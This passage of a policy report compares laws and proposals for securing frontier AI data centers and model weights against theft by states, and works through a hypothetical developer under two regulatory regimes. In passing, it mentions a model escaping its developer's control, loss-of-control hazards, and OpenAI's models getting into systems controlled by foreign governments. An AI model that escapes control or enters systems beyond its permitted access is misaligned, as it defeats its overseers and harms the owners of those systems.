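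China also regulates AI infrastructure mainly through general security law. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to meet one of several grades of protection. Stricter rules apply to "critical information infrastructure", whose operators must check the backgrounds of people in key security posts and assess their systems at least once a year. Government departments decide which networks qualify and don't publish a full list, so outsiders can't tell which AI facilities must follow the stricter rules.

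### Which rules are aimed at state hackers?

Section 6601 of the US defense law addresses state hackers most directly, because it specifies that the NSA's guidance should help stop theft and sabotage by nation-states. Companies are not required to follow the guidance. In October 2026, the Justice Department created an AI task force, which is meant to protect against misuse of AI by state-sponsored actors and criminals, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions but sets no security requirements for operators.

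The June order and memorandum refer more loosely to "adversaries". Section 1513 gives priority to the AI systems that most interest "cyber threat actors", and its comparison with national security systems implies that it is meant to protect against foreign intelligence services. Section 1513 could become the first binding American rule designed to do so, but it would apply only to defense suppliers.

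California's law refers to internal and external parties, which includes foreign spies, but it doesn't require a company to be able to stop them. The European code comes closer, because a company that expects a state to attack must include that state in its security goal. A company could still argue that it doesn't expect such an attack, and the Commission would have to show otherwise. None of these rules requires SL4 or SL5, or an equivalent test against a simulated state attack.

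| Instrument | Who is covered | Security it demands | Who checks | Penalty | State attackers named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework (US) | Developers that choose to take part | None for facilities in the order; the framework is secret | The NSA decides which models are covered | None in the order, but officials have threatened export controls | Only "adversaries" |
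| NSPM-11 (US) | Federal agencies and companies that accept help | Security measures for the government's own AI; only offers of help for other systems | The agencies | Loss of federal contracts for repeatedly acting against its policies | Only "adversaries" |
| White House accord (US) | Six companies | Controls on what models do, with no stated duty to prevent theft | Internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | None | No |
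| Defense law for 2026, Section 1513 (US) | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Defense Department | Physical security and cybersecurity, at its strictest similar to that of national security systems | The Defense Department has to decide | Probably loss of contracts | Implied |
| Defense law for 2026, Section 6601 (US) | The NSA, which has to write the guidance | Advice on preventing theft and sabotage | Nobody | None | Yes |
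| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Published protections for unreleased weights, which the developer must follow | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's | A state oversight office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
| AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access | State authorities | Set by state law | No |
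| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Developers of models with systemic risk | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | The European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million | No, but the code covers any attacker a company expects |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, as introduced) | Larger data centers | Proportionate measures and incident reports | Government regulators | Up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue or £17 million | No |
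| Cybersecurity Law (China) | Network operators, with stricter rules for critical infrastructure | Graded protection, staff checks and yearly assessments | Government departments | Fines and orders to correct problems | No |

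## Should the government regulate operators, certify them, assist them or take them over?

The US government could offer developers nothing more than free advice, or it could build and run their data centers itself. Mitch and colleagues at RAND worked out four models that cover the lighter part of this range. They rated each one for the security it would achieve, how widely companies would comply, and how well it would spare them costs. The last rating appears here as the burden on companies:

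| Approach | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Light |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |

The ratings are judgments based on interviews and on other industries' experience. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one option. They think fear of a catastrophe would justify binding rules, while a milder view of the danger would justify something lighter. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) do take a position, arguing in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility rather than leave it to the companies as a business decision.

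### Voluntary cooperation and public money

Voluntary cooperation is the option closest to American policy in 2026. Companies choose their own defenses, and the government helps write standards, shares intelligence about attackers, and gives developers access to its staff vetting and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in). Some of this help, such as intelligence on foreign hackers' plans, is available only from the government, and accepting it involves little paperwork. But the developers with the weakest security can decline to take part, so Mitch and colleagues expect security to improve only at participating firms.

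The government could make it commercially sensible for operators to defend against state attackers. The Institute for Progress proposed in 2025 that federal agencies do this by helping developers find sites and energy for new campuses, for example at retired coal plants. In the earlier worked example, a security measure left the firm $300 million a year worse off. Help worth slightly more than that each year would persuade the firm to buy the measure, and society would still gain.

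A company could accept the cheap power and neglect the security, so the government would still need inspectors. It would also have to be willing to withdraw its help from a campus that was already running.

Nevo would spend public money on the defenses themselves. He proposes a national sprint toward SL5 to develop tools that companies could adopt quickly if they ever needed them, which he calls "optionality". For instance, the government has methods of protecting chips against tampering, some of which it has been reluctant to share, and the sprint would help chipmakers build them into ordinary products.

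The sprint would also include construction. The Defense or Energy Department would first pay for small pilot sites that run finished models. In an emergency, one of these could protect a model whose strategic importance became clear only after training. The departments would then lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centers, which the government would own and partners would help operate, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo expects this to cost tens of billions of dollars, comparable to Abilene's capital cost of $31.2 billion.

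The best argument for the sprint is that shielded buildings and redesigned chips take years, and preparing them in advance doesn't slow anyone's research. The main objection is that these preparations protect nothing if companies don't use them, and a company may leave the government's secure site empty if its researchers dislike the restrictions. Nevo replies that the government could later require or reward the use of these tools, so his plan postpones the argument over regulation.

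### Certification by an industry body

In the second model, developers would set up a consortium, perhaps by expanding the Frontier Model Forum, and agree on common controls. A member would register its model, assess itself and then undergo an outside audit. A committee would review the results and list certified companies in a public registry. The committee could order a member to fix a problem, and suspend or remove a member that failed to do so.

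The people who run these systems would write the rules, so the rules would probably work in practice, and companies may follow them more willingly than rules from Washington. But the consortium could threaten its members with little except embarrassment. Some companies would leave or never join if it published their failures, while outsiders would learn very little from the certificate if it kept failures secret. Mitch and colleagues point out that even the electric grid's industry body needs powers from the government to enforce its standards.

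Supporters could reply that insurers and large customers might insist on the certificate, so losing it would cost the operator money. But most customers have little reason to pay for protection against foreign states.

### Conditions for selling to the government

The government is one customer that does have such a reason. Under the third model, a developer would need an authorization before federal agencies could use its models. The White House budget office would issue the policy, and new purchasing rules would put it into contracts. An enlarged FedRAMP office would sort uses into high, medium and low impact, and could suspend or revoke an authorization. Outside assessors would check each developer's security plan.

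This approach is voluntary and doesn't need an act of Congress, but its rules may protect only what the government buys. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, although the developers haven't applied all the same controls to the systems on which they build those models. A spy could therefore target the research cluster instead of the well-guarded government copy.

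A stricter authorization could cover development too. But a company that earns most of its revenue elsewhere might then give up its federal contracts, and the government would lose both a supplier and its influence over the company. The government could counter this by being too large a customer for developers to give up, or by persuading banks and hospitals to require the same authorization.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

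OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, is a blueprint for a federal law. Before public release, the most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. CAISI could recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

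Facility security is a small part of the blueprint. Developers would have to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, and report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. They would also hire an independent auditor each year. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers' security and their internal use of powerful models. These assessments matter more for preventing theft than the evaluation before release, because a company may never release its most valuable model.

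Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She raises several problems:

- The blueprint depends on tests, definitions and certified assessors that don't exist yet. It never defines "severe risk", for instance, although several duties rest on the term.
- The evaluation is only as strong as CAISI's staffing, because a developer can release its model once the deadline passes.
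- The annual audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, so a weak framework could pass.
- Congress could override the state laws before the federal system worked, which would leave a period with neither.

OpenAI anticipates part of this criticism. It recommends building up CAISI first, adding duties gradually and overriding state laws only once the federal framework is in place. Khan's worry still applies, because a framework can become law before anyone knows how to carry out the tests. Overriding state laws during that gap would affect existing laws, such as California's SB 53, and could block stronger ones. In November, advisers to California's governor recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent verification and have the power to order an emergency shutdown of a model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading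 AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Anthropic would let the government halt a model, but only in narrow circumstances. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model if officials could foresee it soon killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Poor protection against theft would therefore not be enough by itself.

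Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline of possible legislation on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the legislation would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside each company and require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Checks before training or internal use could cover the unreleased models that a rival state wants most.

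### Government-enforced standards

The fourth RAND model would make security a legal duty. Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator within the Commerce Department. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would make the major policy and enforcement decisions. The regulator would sort developers into tiers by the number of computing operations they used to train a model:

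| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | More than 10²⁶ | A plan for meeting baseline controls and stopping state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
| 2, medium risk | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A plan for meeting baseline controls, yearly audits |
| 3, low risk | Fewer than 10²³ | Registration, baseline controls, self-certification |

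A developer would first register its models and estimate how much computing power it had used. In the upper two tiers, it would then look for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and suppliers, and write a security plan for each site. The baseline controls would specify exactly what to do. Against state attackers, the rules would require a result, such as preventing them from copying or altering the weights, and let the developer choose the method.

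Inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and executives, and compare what they found with the plan. Specialists from the NSA or CISA would try to break in. Companies would report serious incidents within 72 hours and send the regulator a quarterly security summary. Employees could report violations confidentially.

A company that failed would first get a list of corrections, with perhaps 90 days to fix moderate problems and 30 days for critical ones. Mitch and colleagues suggest these fines for companies that still didn't comply:

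| Violation | Example | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Missing documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 |
| Significant | Repeated failure to introduce core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures or willful negligence | $10 million, plus $5 million a day, for instance, until the company fixes the problem |

They also suggest capping the total fine, for example at 2 percent of annual revenue, but this could undermine the fines. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the cap would be $200 million, which a critical violation would reach after 38 days. If the cap were annual, the company would save money by paying the capped fine instead of adopting a measure that left it $300 million a year worse off.

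The regulator's strongest power would be to suspend training or deployment. At a campus like Abilene, 30 idle days would waste about $510 million in capital costs alone. A company would probably take that threat seriously if it believed the regulator would carry it out.

The tiers would also need regular revision. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. The later model would be just as valuable to a thief, but its developer would fall into Tier 2 and might escape the duty to stop state attackers. The board could lower the threshold, but that would cover smaller companies too.

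The high security rating is relative. Mitch and colleagues draw the baseline controls roughly from SL3 and the required results from SL3 and SL4, so even full compliance wouldn't assure anyone that a facility could stop an OC5 operation. The rules would apply to developers, so at Abilene they would bind OpenAI but not Oracle or Crusoe.

### Licenses and resident examiners

Separate licenses would solve that last problem. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how they might work, using Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a license for the data center. OpenAI would need one license to train a model in an approved center and another to offer the finished model to customers. Each company would be responsible for what it controls, and the government could stop a training run from starting in an insecure data center.

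A license puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show that it is secure before it starts operating. Under ordinary standards, it may operate until an inspector finds a violation. Licensing is useful when the harm can't be undone, as with stolen weights. It also causes delay, especially if the agency lacks people who understand AI hardware. Smith considers speed perhaps the agency's most important quality. He suggests the Energy Department as one place to put the agency, because the department's laboratories already run supercomputers and guard nuclear secrets.

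The toughest licensing proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require companies to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was still in committee in November. It is mainly about what AI might do to humanity, but a department that could withdraw a company's permission to operate could also make it improve its security.

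*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper that names no author, proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies. The idea is modeled on the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and on the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether each model's protection against theft and misuse matched the danger it posed. Companies that knowingly concealed serious risks in military and intelligence AI could face penalties and liability for the resulting harm.

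An examiner who works in a facility every day should notice exceptions and shortcuts that a visiting inspector would miss. But each examiner would be one more insider for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. The government could reduce this danger by letting examiners read logs and settings but not copy weights, although this would fall short of the full access the paper proposes. Examiners might also grow too friendly with the people they supervise, or hope to work for them later, so the government would need to rotate them.

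The examiners would work from a common hazard scale, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the paper's proposal, agencies would publish it within six months. That deadline is optimistic, since Khan notes that four years after Congress passed the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. The scale would cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a model that was harmless by those measures but could speed up a rival's AI research might receive too little protection.

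### Public ownership and a state-run project

In June 2026, President Trump said his team would "look into" giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Sanders had just announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. Both men presented public ownership mainly as a way to share AI's benefits.

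Owning shares wouldn't by itself make a facility safer. The government holds 9.9 percent of Intel. But according to Observer's *Nvidia's Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security Officer* (2026), the government received no board seat or right to information, and agreed to vote with the board. A larger stake on better terms could let the government appoint directors and demand security reports. As an owner, it could also order protection against a threat that regulators had not foreseen.

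If the government owned part of an AI company, it would profit from the business it was supposed to restrain, and might be as reluctant as any other shareholder to stop an expensive training run. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warns that foreigners wouldn't trust a company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. This distrust would hurt the company's sales more than its security. Foreign customers may have such doubts anyway, since the government has already made Anthropic cut them off once.

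Observer would rather make a senior officer inside each company responsible for national security. But an officer can hardly overrule a chief executive they report to, and reporting lines can change quickly. In Observer's main example, Nvidia's board announced that its new compliance chief would report to the board, and within a week it had put that officer under the chief executive.

The government could go further and run the project entirely itself, owning the machines and employing or directing the researchers, as it did when it built the atomic bomb. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes security hawks who consider something close to this inevitable. The best argument for it is that one organization would control the buildings, chips, staff and models, and could use security clearances and counterintelligence throughout without having to satisfy shareholders.

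State control didn't stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. An important difference is that the bomb project had no customers, whereas frontier AI began in private companies that sell it to millions of people. Many of the companies' researchers are also foreigners who couldn't easily get security clearances. Merging the companies would give a saboteur a single project to attack, while today an attack that stopped OpenAI would leave Google and Anthropic running.

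The government could instead take over only the most sensitive development and leave commercial services alone. The government-owned data centers Nevo proposes would allow this without nationalizing a company, so they are more practical than a new Manhattan Project.

### Cost, delay and the advantage to large companies

The simplest argument against binding rules is that they would constrain American companies but not Chinese ones. They would keep American developers from undercutting each other on security, but following them could slow those developers down. A delay that keeps a model from being stolen, however, may preserve more of the country's lead than it uses up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Six weeks is about a third of the average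 four-month lead over open-weight models. That much time is worth losing if a rival would otherwise steal the model as soon as it was finished, but not if the delay achieves little.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI rules shouldn't systematically put more cautious developers at a disadvantage. Purely voluntary security does this, because careful companies pay for protection that their competitors can skip. Binding rules reduce the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

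Large incumbents may still benefit from expensive rules. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many companies' safety concerns are genuine. But he also sees a commercial motive, because cheaper open-weight models threaten these companies' position.

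This suspicion applies more to some rules than to others. Requiring government approval for releases could keep an open-weight competitor out of the market. Requiring companies to protect their weights from theft would have little effect on a competitor that gives its weights away, and would cost the most for the companies with the most to protect. A high threshold would exempt most start-ups, and free government penetration tests, which the NSA and CISA already offer defense contractors, would help the next company that crosses it.

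### Box-ticking and the government's own breaches

Mitch and colleagues warn that overly burdensome regulation can lead to superficial compliance. The best remedy is to test a facility's defenses by attacking it. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to do this every quarter against strategically important AI systems, using break-ins, deception, insiders' passwords and zero-days.

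The number of tests seems manageable. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so testing each one quarterly would take about 20 exercises a year, compared with the 33 that nuclear inspectors ran in 2025. AI exercises would probably take much longer, though, and a developer may have many sites. Agencies may also hesitate to use their best zero-days, because the tested company would learn about the flaws and want them fixed. Without those zero-days, a test would be easier to withstand than a real attack by a leading state.

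Another objection is that the government can't teach security when it fails to protect its own systems. Chinese hackers have read the State Department's email and spent months in an Army National Guard network. In July, OpenAI's models got into systems that the Australian and Canadian governments control, according to Tom's Hardware.

Poor security in some government departments is a good reason not to move every model into government hands, but a weaker argument against inspections. The NSA's hackers can find a hole in OpenAI's network even if another department's email is badly protected. Poor government security does make the RAND plan risky, because a regulator that collected every developer's security plan and vulnerability scans would hold a guide to breaking into all of them. Inspectors could instead read the most sensitive documents at each company's premises and leave them there.

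### Presidential discretion and concentration of power

A president could use security powers to punish a company or favor its competitor. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two leading models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government, and calls for an option between inaction and shutdown. Operators who saw that outage may hesitate to give inspectors a complete list of their weaknesses.

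But the government did this without any new AI law, and it may have other powers. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defense. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, discussed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reported threat in February to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over safety guardrails. At that time, the act had been extended only through September 2026. So blocking new regulation would not free companies from political pressure.

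A well-written law could reduce the pressure. Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department go to a judge and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Khan notes that binding federal rules normally require public comment and a reasoned basis for each change. But public comment takes time, the president would appoint the RAND plan's board, and Congress could make the standards so vague that officials could justify almost anything.

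Leicht thinks tighter state control of AI is inevitable and fears it could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Fist and colleagues want to avoid any regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Strict security can concentrate power this way even without bad intentions, because it limits how many people can see what a powerful model is doing.

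Protecting weights doesn't require the government to control how people use the model. An inspector who checks whether anyone could copy the weights doesn't need the power to run the model or choose its customers. The government could also divide the work, with one agency setting standards, another testing defenses, and a court deciding whether to stop a company. Government ownership and a state-run project carry a greater risk of abuse, because the same officials would control the model and be responsible for guarding it.

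### One company under two regimes

Suppose a developer called Larkfield earns $10 billion a year. It has a public chatbot and a stronger unreleased model, each trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It rents its research cluster from a cloud company and sells a version of the chatbot to two federal departments.

If the government required authorization for federal use, Larkfield would spend the first months agreeing with the FedRAMP office on how sensitive the departments' work was. It would then write a security plan, hire an approved assessor and fix whatever the assessor found. Once authorized, it would scan for known flaws and report incidents. If it failed, it would lose two customers. Larkfield could leave its research cluster as it was unless the rules also covered development.

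Under government-enforced standards, Larkfield would be in Tier 1. It would register both models and write a plan that covered the research cluster as well as the public service. Introducing the SL3 controls would probably take six to 12 months. Inspectors would visit, and government specialists would attack its systems. If they stole an administrator's password and used it to reach the unreleased weights, Larkfield might get 30 days to fix the problem. If the cause lay in the cloud company's management network, Larkfield would have to persuade that company to act, because the regulator would have no direct authority over it.

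At the end of the first year, the likely results of various attacks might look like this:

| Attack | With federal authorization | With government-enforced standards |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a stolen password against the government version | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| State hackers copy the unreleased model in a routine operation | Probably succeeds | Harder, but may succeed until Larkfield reaches SL4 |
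| A bribed administrator copies the unreleased model | Probably succeeds | Harder if two people must approve access |
| A spy records a meeting about a new training method | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| A state tampers with accelerators before delivery | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |
| A leading state makes Larkfield a top priority | Probably succeeds | Probably succeeds |

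These are rough judgments based on what each regime covers and how long the work takes. The recorded meeting is a realistic threat. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. No court had decided the case at the time of the article, which doesn't link the engineer to a foreign government. He was a Saudi citizen with US permanent residency, so the deemed-export rules wouldn't have treated him as a foreign person. A standard based on the SL levels wouldn't help much either, because those levels protect weights. The regulator would have to add protections for algorithmic insights, such as sweeping meeting rooms for hidden devices.

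Larkfield couldn't stop the last two attacks in its first year, because it can't buy tamper-resistant accelerators and no SL5 building exists. A fine wouldn't change that. The kind of public funding Nevo proposes might, but only after several years of research and construction. Until then, Larkfield could reduce its losses by keeping fewer copies of its best model and giving fewer people access to them.
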